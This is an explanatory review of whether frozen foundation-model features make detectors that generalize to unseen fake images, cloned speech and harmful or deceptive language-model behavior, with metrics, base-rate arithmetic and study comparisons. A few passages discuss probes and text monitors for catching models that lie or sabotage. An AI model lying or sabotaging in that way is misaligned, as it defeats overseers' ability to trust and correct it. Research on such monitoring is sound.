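# Do foundation-model representations make better general-purpose misbehavior detectors?

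## What is being compared, and how is generalization measured?

A misbehavior detector is a program that scores how likely an input, such as a photograph, a voice recording or a request to a chatbot, is to be fake, harmful or deceptive. Researchers in media forensics build these detectors to separate real images and speech from synthetic ones. Researchers in AI safety build them to catch harmful requests to language models, as well as lies and sabotage by the models themselves. Both groups can collect examples only of misbehavior they already know about, but their detectors also have to cope with image generators, voice cloners and kinds of lie that appear later.

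In media forensics, developers often get good results by training a small classifier on the numbers that an unmodified foundation model computes for each image or recording. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Safety researchers do something similar when they train a probe, which is a small classifier on a language model's activations, the internal vectors the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Whether probes work as well depends on the methods they have to beat and on how much the test cases differ from the training data. A detector counts as general-purpose only if it works on kinds of misbehavior absent from its training data.

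### Features and classifiers

Almost every detector has two parts. The first turns the input into a list of numbers called features, and the second, the classifier, turns those features into a score. Detectors differ mainly in where the features come from.

Engineered features are measurements that people choose for the task. For an image, they might be the strength of each spatial frequency, or a co-occurrence matrix, which counts how often two pixel values appear next to each other. *Classical Machine Learning Baselines for Deepfake Audio Detection on the Fake-or-Real Dataset* (2026) uses typical features for speech, including a clip's energy and its spectral centroid, which is roughly the average of its frequencies weighted by their strength. For text, they can be counts of words and short phrases. A person can explain what each measurement means, but someone has to guess beforehand which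 ones will reveal a fake.

To train a network for a specific task, developers show it labelled examples and adjust all of its weights until its outputs match the labels, so its features take shape during training. Some developers start from random weights, or "from scratch". Many instead fine-tune a pretrained network, which means they continue training its weights on the new task. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) uses a fine-tuned ResNet-50, pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, as its main baseline.

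A frozen encoder is a pretrained model whose weights stay fixed. The vector it computes for an input, called the pretrained representation, provides the features for a small classifier, which is the only part trained to detect fakes. Ojha and colleagues used the image encoder from CLIP, a model that was trained to match images with captions on 400 million pairs, but not to tell real images from fake ones.

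In practice, these categories overlap. *Multi-Speaker Conversational Audio Deepfake* (2026) tests three systems on the same recordings: a network that takes linear-frequency cepstral coefficients (a compact engineered description of a sound's spectrum) as input; RawNet2, which learns from the raw waveform; and the pretrained speech model wav2vec 2.0. Even the system with engineered features contains a trained neural network. The term "specialized detector" covers any system designed or trained for one forensic task, and such a system may well contain a pretrained model.

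### The linear classifier

For a vector of d features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), a linear classifier computes a weighted sum:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The classifier then passes the score through the sigmoid function, σ(score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. It learns only the weights w and the bias b. Ojha and colleagues use a CLIP vector with 768 entries, so their classifier has 768 weights and one bias. Training makes the output high on bad examples and low on good ones by minimizing the sum of −log σ(score) over the bad examples and −log(1 − σ(score)) over the good ones. *SSAFE* (2026), which uses exactly this classifier on a frozen image encoder, labels an image fake if the output is at least 0.5, but a developer can pick any other threshold.

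The vector w is a direction in feature space, and the score measures how far an input lies along it. The method can therefore work only if the frozen features already put most fakes on one side of a flat boundary. Researchers treat a linear classifier's success as evidence about the encoder because the classifier is too simple to contribute much to separating fakes from real inputs.

Freezing also has practical advantages. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a very large network on a small dataset can damage what it had learned. With a frozen network, the developer computes the features once for the whole dataset and can compare encoders without differences in how long or how hard each one was fine-tuned affecting the result. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) falls between freezing and full fine-tuning, since it leaves the original weights alone and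 trains small matrices added to them. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tests it alongside frozen encoders. A linear probe on a language model uses the same formula, with an extra step to combine the scores of many tokens.

### Testing on unseen sources

An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same sources as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from other sources, and performance on it is called transfer. Only an out-of-distribution test can expose a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the property the detector should find. For example, if every fake in the training set came from one generator that leaves a characteristic blemish, a classifier that detects only the blemish will still pass in-distribution tests.

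Image forensics usually keeps the training and test generators strictly separate. Ojha and colleagues trained on fakes from a single generator, ProGAN, which is a generative adversarial network (GAN) and produces an image in one pass. Their test set included other GANs and diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step. In speech, the training, development and evaluation parts of the ASVspoof 5 dataset contain 8, 8 and 16 spoofing algorithms, with no overlap, according to *BreathNet* (2026). For language models, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless instructions, then tested them on harmful and harmless prompts from collections not used in training.

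"Unseen" test data can differ from the training data to varying degrees. Another GAN differs less from ProGAN than a diffusion model does, and a new collection of harmful prompts is a smaller change than a new kind of harm. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, made all their test sets differ from the training data, for instance by hiding a request in a prompt of up to about a million tokens. But all the bad requests, in both training and testing, were cyberattacks. The tests were demanding tests of transfer, but they don't establish whether the probes are general-purpose in the strict sense.

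The harmless examples should change too, because a detector can fail on new data by flagging harmless behavior as well as by missing misbehavior. Kramár and colleagues drew harmless validation prompts from conversations unrelated to coding and harmless test prompts from coding requests.

### The metrics

Once a developer fixes a threshold, two numbers describe a detector's performance. Recall is the share of bad cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both but never lowers either.

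Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector labels correctly, is misleading when one class is much larger than the other, so researchers often average the accuracy on the two classes. One classifier that Ojha and colleagues tested labelled 99.61% of real images correctly but only 3.05% of the fakes from a latent diffusion model. On a test set with 99 real images for every fake, its plain accuracy would be 98.6%, but its average over the two classes is 51.33%, close to random guessing.

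AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random bad example scores above a random good one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also expresses AUROC as 1 minus the average false-positive rate when the threshold is set at the score of each bad example in turn, a form that is useful below.

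Speech researchers prefer the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of good cases wrongly flagged equals the share of bad cases missed. Lower is better. Image researchers often report average precision, which is the share of flags that are right, averaged over different levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common bad cases are in the test set.

AUROC and the equal error rate measure how well a detector ranks cases, but not whether the developer's threshold will still suit new data. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, describe a speech detector with an equal error rate of 11.2% on recordings from a new source. That rate assumes a threshold chosen using the correct labels for those recordings. With the threshold from its original data, the detector rejected 78.7% of genuine speech and accepted 0.3% of the fakes.

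### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company runs a detector on a million interactions with a language model, of which 1 in 10,000 is bad. The detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad interactions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good interactions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All interactions | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

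Of the 10,089 flags, 90 are right. That is 0.9%. Perfect recall would hardly help, since 100 correct flags among 10,099 is still just under 1%. In general, with base rate π (the share of bad cases), recall R and false-positive rate F:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When π is tiny, the term with F is much larger than the other one. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects network break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. The effect also appears when the target is less rare. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of language models as citation checkers, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right if 2% of citations were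 bad.

AUROC reflects none of this, because it compares bad cases with good ones regardless of how many there are of each. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) showed this by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. At the same recall and false-positive rate, precision was 0.87 with nine good cases for every bad one and 0.39 with ninety-nine, while the AUROC did not change. They consider this a strength of AUROC, and it is one when comparing two detectors, but AUROC is not enough for deciding whether to switch a detector on.

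In the form of AUROC given by McDermott and colleagues, a value of 0.99 means that, on average, 1% of good cases score above a bad one. Among a million interactions, that is about 10,000. The detector in the table does somewhat better, with an AUROC of about 0.995 if good and bad scores both follow bell curves of equal width. Raising its threshold until half of its flags were right would still cut its recall from 90% to about 36%.

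Two detectors can also have the same AUROC but different recall at a given false-positive rate. Richardson and colleagues simulated such a pair, in which one detector had higher recall at low false-positive rates and the other at high ones. For rare misbehavior, recall at a low, stated false-positive rate is therefore more useful than AUROC. Kramár and colleagues address the same concern when choosing a threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

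A detector can be useful even when 99% of its flags are wrong, if a slower and more careful check follows. The one in the table narrows a million interactions to about 10,000 and misses only 10 of the 100 bad ones. It would be a poor basis for suspending accounts automatically.

### Three separate claims

People who say that foundation-model representations make better detectors may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

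The claim may mean that pretrained features beat engineered features. A fair test gives both sets of features the same training data and classifiers of similar power. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on fake images and speech. For language models, the nearest equivalent is to compare a probe with a classifier trained on word counts. Wang and colleagues did this for harmful prompts, but their test prompts came from the same collections as their training data.

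They may mean that pretrained features beat a network trained for the task. This is harder to establish, because the rival network is often smaller or older, so the frozen encoder may win on size alone. Ojha and colleagues controlled for this by also training the CLIP encoder itself to tell real from fake, so the two detectors differed only in whether the encoder's weights were frozen. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) cites newer studies that compare linear classifiers on modern encoders with specialized detectors, using images gathered in the wild. The evidence for this claim comes mainly from image and speech forensics.

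Or they may mean that probes on activations beat a text monitor, which is a language model that judges another model's visible words or actions without access to its activations. Evidence from media forensics doesn't bear on this claim, because the text monitor is also a foundation model with its own pretrained representations. If the monitor wins, that counts against probes and not against foundation models. The comparison is also uneven because a text monitor usually works from written instructions, while a probe works from labelled examples. An attack that is new to the probe's training set is therefore not new to the monitor in the same sense. The relevant evidence comes from direct comparisons on the same interactions, such as the one Kramár and colleagues made between probes and prompted Gemini models.

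Many experiments on deception probes don't compare the probe with another method. Researchers train the probe on one kind of lie, test it on another, and measure how much performance drops. These experiments provide evidence about whether a probe is general-purpose, which beating a weak baseline can't establish.

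## Do pretrained features catch fake images and speech made by unseen methods?

Pretrained features mostly do catch fake images made by unseen methods. With a linear classifier trained on fakes from one generator, the best frozen encoders now recognize fakes from more than twenty others. They also work on images collected from social media, where detectors built around frequency or pixel cues do little better than guessing. But not every encoder works this well, and the one that started this line of work in 2023 now does almost as badly on social media images as the detectors it was meant to replace. For speech, good pretrained encoders cut the error on new sources by about half or more, but they all remain close to chance on the hardest collection of recordings. Engineered features still seem to help when combined with an encoder.

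### A network that learned one fingerprint

Before 2023, researchers usually built fake-image detectors by training a whole network on real and fake examples. Ojha and colleagues examined a well-known one, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on 360,000 ProGAN fakes in 20 object categories and 360,000 real photographs. Its developers had blurred and compressed some of the training images at random to help it generalize. It transferred fairly well to other GANs, detecting 62.9% of the fakes from CycleGAN and 59.1% of those from GauGAN, and it almost never flagged a real image. It did much worse on other kinds of generators. As mentioned earlier, it detected only 3.05% of the fakes from a latent diffusion model. It detected 4.67% of those from another diffusion model and 4.9% of those from an open-source version of DALL-E, an autoregressive model, which builds an image piece by piece.

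The network labelled nearly everything real, and Ojha and colleagues examined the features it had learned to find out why. They plotted the features of four groups of images in two dimensions: ProGAN fakes, the real photographs ProGAN was trained on, latent diffusion fakes, and real images from the diffusion model's training data. The ProGAN fakes formed one tight cluster, and the other three groups were mixed together in a second. "Real" had become what the paper calls a sink class, which holds anything that does not look like a ProGAN fake.

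GAN fakes can probably be recognized by a pattern in their fine detail. Ojha and colleagues subtracted a blurred copy from each image, averaged the remainders over 2,000 images per source, and computed the frequency spectrum of the average. The spectra of two GANs showed a distinct repeating pattern, while those of two diffusion models lacked it and resembled the spectrum of real images. The pattern alone is enough to separate ProGAN fakes from photographs, so the network could do well in training without learning what real photographs have in common. It relied on the pattern instead, which left it without that cue when it was given images from diffusion models.

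A badly placed threshold explains only part of the failure. When Ojha and colleagues used the correct labels to choose the best threshold for each test source, the network's average accuracy over all 19 test sets rose from 64.7% to 76.3%. A detector using the frozen features described next reached 84.3% without this tuning.

### Classifying with frozen CLIP features

The remedy that Ojha and colleagues proposed was to use features that nobody had trained to separate real from fake. They passed the same ProGAN fakes and real photographs through the frozen CLIP image encoder and tried two classifiers on the resulting vectors. One was the linear classifier described earlier. The other, nearest neighbor, involves no training at all. It stores the vectors of all the training images and labels a new image x fake if

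min over fakes f of d(φ(x), φ(f)) < min over real images r of d(φ(x), φ(r)),

where φ(x) is the CLIP vector of x and d is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths. A variant takes a vote among several neighbors, and the size of the vote made little difference.

On eight test sets from diffusion and autoregressive models, the better of two versions of the fine-tuned ResNet-50 averaged about 59% accuracy. Nearest neighbor averaged about 85% and the linear classifier 82%. Ojha and colleagues report these gains as 25.90 and 23.39 percentage points.

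Those gains are measured against the fine-tuned network, but the strongest rival on these eight sets was a network that judged small patches of the image. It averaged about 73%, even though it scored only 75% on ProGAN itself. Against this network, the advantage of frozen CLIP features shrinks to about 12 points for nearest neighbor and 9 for the linear classifier. A network fed co-occurrence matrices averaged about 69%. Another detector used the image's frequency spectrum and learned from CycleGAN fakes. It was almost perfect on CycleGAN and on StarGAN, whose spectra look alike, but close to 50% on nearly everything else.

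The clearest evidence for freezing comes from the control experiment with a fully trained CLIP encoder. On the same eight test sets, the frozen encoder averaged 82%, while the fully trained one averaged about 52%, slightly worse than the ResNet-50. Size and pretraining data can't explain the gap between the two CLIP encoders.

The choice of pretraining mattered too. Ojha and colleagues repeated the linear experiment with two encoders trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and neither transferred nearly as well as CLIP. One comparison used a ResNet-50 for both CLIP and the ImageNet encoder, so architecture can't explain that gap. CLIP had learned from far more images, and from captions instead of single labels, but the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

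The linear classifier also transferred in the other direction. When trained on latent diffusion fakes, it reached an average precision of about 97% on GAN images, compared with 60% for a fully trained network. The two families of generator therefore share something that CLIP's features capture, although Ojha and colleagues could not identify it.

The frozen features did worse in some cases. On CRN, an older image synthesizer, the linear classifier's accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 87.6% for the fine-tuned ResNet-50. Yet the linear classifier's average precision on CRN was 96.7%, so it ranked the images well and only its threshold was wrong. This threshold problem recurs in most later studies.

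### A few examples are enough if they are varied

Ojha and colleagues used 720,000 training images. Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* that a tiny fraction of that number is enough. They fed the captions of real photographs to a latent diffusion model to produce pairs of real and fake images on the same subject. Without this pairing, a classifier could separate the two classes by subject rather than by signs of fakery, for example if most of the real images showed dogs and most of the fakes showed cars. The team then fitted a linear support vector machine, which chooses the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, to features from CLIP's next-to-last layer.

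The average AUROC over 18 generators was 0.884 with 1,000 pairs and 0.898 with 10,000. On the same test, the linear classifier of Ojha and colleagues scored 0.841, and the best of the other earlier detectors, a network trained on 360,000 images, scored 0.842. Even ten pairs gave good results on GAN and diffusion images, but not on images from commercial tools such as Midjourney and DALL-E 3.

The margin widened when Cozzolino and colleagues cropped, shrank and compressed the test images, much as social networks do. Most of the earlier detectors then scored between 0.49 and 0.62, and the best reached 0.72. The CLIP detector trained on 10,000 pairs fell to 0.781, or to 0.852 if some of its training images had gone through similar processing.

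The choice of training images mattered more than their number. With the same encoder and 10,000 real and 10,000 fake images in each case, training on photographs from the varied COCO collection and latent diffusion fakes gave an average AUROC of 0.885. Training on LSUN photographs and ProGAN fakes, the combination Ojha and colleagues had used, gave 0.727. On images from commercial tools, the first combination scored 0.805 and the second 0.447, which is worse than chance. A narrow training set can therefore ruin the good transfer that a frozen encoder can make possible.

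But the AUROC of 0.805 on commercial tools came with an accuracy of only 52.6% at the standard threshold of 0.5. Adding training images sometimes lowered accuracy, because the best threshold for new generators moved away from 0.5. The CLIP detector also missed signs of fakery that an older kind of detector picked up. Cozzolino and colleagues combined it with a network that relies on fine pixel traces, and labeled an image real only if both detectors did. That raised the average AUROC from 0.894 to 0.930 and accuracy from 73.1% to 80.5%. On cropped and compressed images, where the fine traces are weaker, AUROC rose by only about 0.01.

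### How the result has aged

By 2026 the test images had become much harder. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) trained a range of detectors on fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 diffusion model, and tested them on three kinds of data. GenImage is a standard benchmark with images from eight generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4. The "in the wild" figure averages results on four collections from social media and internet forums, where nobody controlled which generators people used or how they edited the images. AIGI-Now covers nine recent generators, including closed ones such as GPT-4o, and half of its images are heavily degraded to destroy fine traces.

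The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over real and fake images, so 50 is chance.

| Detector | What it works from | GenImage | In the wild | AIGI-Now |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gram-Net | texture statistics | 75.6 | 53.6 | 65.1 |
| NPR | relations between neighboring pixels | 83.8 | 56.0 | 61.9 |
| FreqNet | frequency content | 84.0 | 57.1 | 62.2 |
| CLIP, linear | frozen encoder (2021) | 81.7 | 61.7 | 53.1 |
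| DDA | DINOv2 encoder with specialized training | 89.0 | 85.0 | 69.5 |
| Perception Encoder, linear | frozen encoder (2025) | 93.8 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| DINOv3, linear | frozen encoder (2025) | 96.4 | 94.0 | 86.4 |

The CLIP row shows the method of Ojha and colleagues, retrained on the newer fakes, and it no longer stands out. FreqNet and NPR beat it on GenImage, and all three detectors with engineered cues beat it on AIGI-Now. It leads those three by five to eight points in the wild, but at 61.7% it would be of little use. If CLIP were the only pretrained model tested, it would be fair to conclude that pretrained features are no better than engineered ones.

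Results from DINOv3 and the Perception Encoder change that conclusion. DINOv3 learned from images without captions, by a procedure that encourages it to give similar vectors to different views of the same image. The Perception Encoder learned from images and captions, as CLIP did. Like CLIP, each was used as a frozen encoder with one linear layer on top, and both far outperformed every detector with engineered cues on all three tests.

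The engineered detectors failed as Ojha and colleagues had described three years earlier, by labelling fakes as real. On Chameleon, one of the four in-the-wild collections, Gram-Net caught 4.4% of the fakes, NPR 4.6% and FreqNet 9.0%, while each labelled more than 98% of the real images correctly. DINOv3 caught 89.5% of the fakes and labelled 93.3% of the real images correctly. Some older encoders made the opposite error and labelled many real images as fake. MetaCLIP, a 2023 model in the style of CLIP, caught 91.4% of the fakes on Chameleon but also flagged nearly two thirds of the real images.

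AIGI-Now suggests that engineered cues work when images keep their fine detail. On GPT-4o images that did, the engineered detector NPR was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% for DINOv3. On the degraded images, NPR fell to 50.0%, while DINOv3 reached 96.0%. A forensic laboratory with original files might still want the engineered detector, but a social network would not, because it sees images after several rounds of resizing and compression.

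#### How fair the comparison is

Gram-Net, NPR and FreqNet are all trained networks whose input or structure directs them toward a cue that people chose, so the table does not compare purely engineered features with pretrained ones. The choice of cue and the fitting of features to one generator could each handicap these networks, and the results cannot separate the two effects.

DDA, the strongest specialized detector in the wild, is built on a foundation model. Its developers started from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and trained it on real images that they had passed through the compression stage of a diffusion model. DDA scores 85.0% in the wild, while a linear layer on frozen DINOv2 scores 63.6%. This gap of more than 20 points reflects different training data as well as a different method, because Zhou and colleagues used DDA's published weights but retrained every other detector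 on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Size alone also seems unlikely to explain the DINOv3 model's advantage over the CLIP encoder, even though DINOv3 has about 7 billion parameters, many times more than CLIP. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of the Perception Encoder comparable in size to the CLIP encoder, and it still scored 28 points higher than CLIP in the wild.

Within the DINOv3 family, however, larger models did perform better. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* repeated the linear experiment on a version of GenImage corrected for biases in the original, and took its real test images from a different collection. Across ten generators, nine of them unseen, average AUROC was 0.896 for a small DINOv3 model, 0.941 for a larger one and 0.988 for the 7-billion-parameter version. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, scored 0.849, and MetaCLIP 2,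 from 2025, scored 0.969. Since different researchers with cleaner data found the same gap between older and newer encoders, quirks of GenImage are unlikely to have caused it.

*SSAFE* also tests detectors on the AIGIBench benchmark, with ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the training generators. Three detectors with engineered cues, Gram-Net, FreqNet and NPR, had accuracies of 58.6%, 66.2% and 67.9%, and the CLIP classifier had 72.5%. The best specialized detector reached 79.4%, and a linear layer on the Perception Encoder reached 88.5%. As in the wild, CLIP is ahead of the engineered cues and the Perception Encoder is well ahead of CLIP, though the latter gap is 16 points here instead of 28. Replacing the 288,000 training images with 10,000 selected for variety raised the Perception Encoder's accuracy slightly, to 89.4%, which fits what Cozzolino and colleagues had found with CLIP.

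### Which encoder, and should it stay frozen?

Knowing only that an encoder is pretrained says little about how well it will detect fakes, since both CLIP, at 61.7%, and DINOv3, at 94.0%, are pretrained. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) compared eight frozen encoders with the same classifier on top, using five unseen generators from GenImage. The three encoders trained on images and text, including CLIP, had average AUROCs between 0.856 and 0.881. DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored 0.947 and 0.988. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, scored 0.847. The two weakest, I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, learn by predicting the features of hidden parts instead of their pixels, and scored 0.719 and 0.691. V-JEPA 2 is a recent and capable model, so choosing a modern encoder isn't enough to ensure good detection.

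Researchers disagree about which kind of pretraining is best. *SSAFE* compared how real and fake images were laid out in several feature spaces, before training any classifier. The two groups separated clearly in encoders trained on images and text, above all the Perception Encoder, but overlapped considerably in DINOv3. *SSAFE* concluded that learning from text helps. Giakoumoglou and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite from their trained classifiers.

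The two findings are partly compatible. A two-dimensional plot shows the main ways in which images differ, and it can hide a direction that a linear classifier can use. The plot also used one of the smaller DINOv3 models. The scores Zhou and colleagues report suggest that neither family is better on every collection. The Perception Encoder was ahead on Chameleon, 95.9% to 91.4%, and DINOv3 was ahead on WildRF, 96.1% to 83.6%. A developer choosing between them would have to test both on images like the ones the detector will see.

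Studies also disagree about whether to leave the encoder frozen. When Zhou and colleagues adapted DINOv3 with LoRA, its accuracy on Chameleon dropped from 91.4% to 80.3%, or to 71.8% with larger added matrices. The Perception Encoder's accuracy dropped even more. Zhou and colleagues took these results as a warning against changing the encoder at all. But *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* reports that LoRA raised DINOv3's average AUROC from 0.988 to 0.995.

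Giakoumoglou and colleagues offer a partial explanation: the result depends on when training stops. They trained on XPlainVerse, a collection of AI-edited images, and tested on GenImage. Frozen DINOv3 had an AUROC of 0.988. With LoRA, the checkpoint that did best on held-out XPlainVerse images scored 0.950 on GenImage, while the one that did best on Chameleon, an unrelated dataset, scored 0.997. Every checkpoint was nearly perfect on XPlainVerse, so those scores could not be used to predict which ones would transfer. Adaptation can apparently improve on a frozen encoder, but the developer needs labelled images from an unrelated source to know when to stop. A developer without such images is safer keeping the encoder frozen.

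In the same experiments, a detector using frozen DINOv3 and trained on XPlainVerse had an AUROC of only 0.799 on Chameleon, where Zhou and colleagues got 91.4% accuracy with frozen DINOv3. Giakoumoglou and colleagues used a smaller DINOv3, a more elaborate classifier and different training images, and any of these differences could explain the weaker result. A high score in one study therefore doesn't mean that every detector built on the same encoder will do well.

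Retraining can also greatly improve a detector that uses an older encoder. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested several complete detectors on 14 unseen generators. RINE, which uses CLIP features, had an average AUROC of 0.638 with its published weights and 0.879 after retraining on XPlainVerse. SPAI, which looks for unusual frequency spectra, rose only from 0.812 to 0.829. Their own detector, DINOv3 with LoRA, reached 0.974. With the same training data, SPAI came last of these three, but it was only 0.05 behind RINE.

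### Speech: what the features are

Engineered features for speech are usually cepstral coefficients, which summarize the shape of a sound's spectrum in a few numbers. The computation starts by cutting the recording into short overlapping windows, for example 25 milliseconds long with a new one every 10 milliseconds. For each window it measures the energy E₁, …, E_M in M frequency bands, takes logarithms and applies a cosine transform:

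cₙ = Σₘ log(Eₘ) · cos(πn(m − ½)/M)

The first coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum, and the later ones describe its finer ripples. The common variants differ in how they divide the frequencies. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC) follow human hearing, with narrow bands at low frequencies and wide ones at high frequencies. Linear-frequency coefficients (LFCC) use bands of equal width, which preserves high-frequency detail, where synthesis often leaves traces. Constant-Q coefficients (CQCC) use a different transform, which has long windows for low frequencies and short windows for high ones.

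The pretrained alternatives are self-supervised encoders, which learn from recordings without human labels. Their pretraining doesn't involve telling real speech from fake. Wav2vec 2.0 hides stretches of a recording and learns to identify the true content of each gap among decoys. XLS-R applies the same method to about 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. WavLM learns to predict a category for each hidden stretch in speech overlaid with noise or another voice.

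### Twenty speech encoders on new recordings

Ali, Adupa and colleagues (2026) compared 20 self-supervised encoders under identical conditions in *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*. They froze each encoder, took a learned weighted average of its layers, averaged the result over time and trained a small classifier on it. All the training data came from ASVspoof 2019, a set of studio-quality recordings with known synthesis methods. The test sets ranged from other recordings in the same collection to fakes found online.

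The table shows equal error rates in percent for some of the encoders, where 50 is chance.

| Features | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | Famous Figures | Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Filterbank energies (not pretrained) | 42.8 | 49.8 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 47.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 7.7 | 20.0 | 40.5 | 44.4 | 55.8 |
| SSAST | 11.7 | 31.2 | 47.1 | 36.9 | 40.2 |
| WavLM Large | 2.3 | 17.5 | 24.3 | 35.4 | 49.7 |
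| UniSpeech-SAT | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 46.6 | 49.8 |
| XLS-R | 2.0 | 14.4 | 20.1 | 29.6 | 45.4 |

XLS-R had the lowest average error over all eight test sets, 17.4%. Its error on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of English-speaking celebrities and politicians, was ten times its error on ASVspoof 2019 but less than half that of the filterbank energies. None of the features worked on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a set of fakes that circulated in 2024. SSAST was the best encoder on that set, with an error of 40.2%, but was among the worst on In-the-Wild. UniSpeech-SAT was the best on In-the-Wild but close to chance on Famous Figures. Ali and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences mean little, but these changes in ranking are far too large to be noise.

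The ASVspoof 5 figures may overstate how well XLS-R and WavLM detect fake speech. Ali and colleagues point out that the dataset derives from a speech collection that may overlap with those encoders' pretraining data.

In *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026) made 12,000 fake recordings with three recent systems of different design and used them to test detectors built on pretrained speech models. Detectors that worked against one system often failed against another. A detector based on Whisper, a speech recognition model, had particular difficulty with fakes from a system built on a language model. The researchers work for a company that sells a rival detector, which did best in their tests, so their results for the other detectors need independent confirmation.

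### How well engineered features can do

The filterbank row in the table doesn't represent engineered features well. Its error is 42.8% even on ASVspoof 2019, where training and test data come from the same collection, because averaging raw band energies over a whole recording discards most of the useful information. The benchmark compares encoders with each other well, but it provides little evidence of how well the best engineered features can do.

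An earlier study, *A Robust Audio Deepfake Detection System via Multi-View Feature* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), gave engineered features a better chance. It fed 14 kinds of features to the same type of trained network, a ResNet-18, again with ASVspoof 2019 as the training data. On that collection's own test set, engineered features had errors from 4.9% to 15.4%, and the best of them beat two self-supervised encoders, HuBERT (6.8%) and WavLM (7.2%). On In-the-Wild, the self-supervised encoders did better. HuBERT had an error of 27.5%, XLS-R 29.2% and WavLM 30.5%, while the five engineered features ranged from 50.6% for a mel spectrogram to 75.4% for MFCC.

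An error above 50% is worse than guessing, which means that the detector tends to rate fake recordings as more genuine than real ones. MFCC features still distinguish real from fake recordings in In-the-Wild. If Yang and colleagues had reversed every score, the error would have been 24.6%, lower than HuBERT's. But a developer would need labelled examples of the new data to know that the scores needed reversing. The network had evidently learned a shortcut, perhaps something about recording conditions, that marks fakes in ASVspoof 2019 but genuine speech in In-the-Wild.

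Pretraining did not prevent high error rates. AudioMAE, an encoder that learns to reconstruct hidden parts of a spectrogram, had an error of 75.4%, about the same as MFCC and worse than the other four engineered features. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause is its pretraining data, a broad collection of sounds that is only partly speech. SSAST, which was pretrained partly on the same collection, also did badly on In-the-Wild in the comparison by Ali and colleagues. Whisper learned from more than 680,000 hours of speech and still had an error of 42.7%, possibly because learning to transcribe speech trains a model to focus on the words more than on how they sound. As with images, the type of pretraining matters at least as much as the amount.

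### Getting more out of the same encoder

The classifier also makes a large difference in speech. Yang and colleagues list results from other groups who used XLS-R with different classifiers on In-the-Wild. Those systems had error rates of 36.6% to 46.4%, compared with 29.2% for Yang and colleagues' own system.

In *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026) got the error down to 4.94%. They kept XLS-R frozen and trained the final classifier only on ASVspoof 2019. Earlier research had shown that XLS-R's 24 main layers encode different things, from acoustic detail in the early layers to linguistic content in the late ones. Beheshti and colleagues first trained a small classifier on each layer and ranked the layers by how well these classifiers did on six datasets. They then trained the final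 classifier, a neural network with 1.34 million parameters, on the four layers they had chosen.

The ranking used labelled data from In-the-Wild and the other test collections, so 4.94% is somewhat optimistic for a truly new source. The effect is probably modest, because an earlier system that used every layer had an error of about 7%. Both figures are far below the 20.1% that Ali and colleagues got from the same frozen encoder with a simple weighted average, and the 34.8% of AASIST, a specialized network that learns from raw audio and has an error of 0.83% on ASVspoof 2019.

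Beheshti and colleagues also found that a linear classifier (logistic regression) on the features of a single layer was close to chance on new datasets, so they used an ensemble of decision trees to rank the layers. This differs from images, where a linear layer on a good encoder outperforms much more elaborate detectors. The frozen speech features seem to contain the information that separates real from fake on new sources, but not along one direction that a linear classifier can find from ASVspoof 2019 alone.

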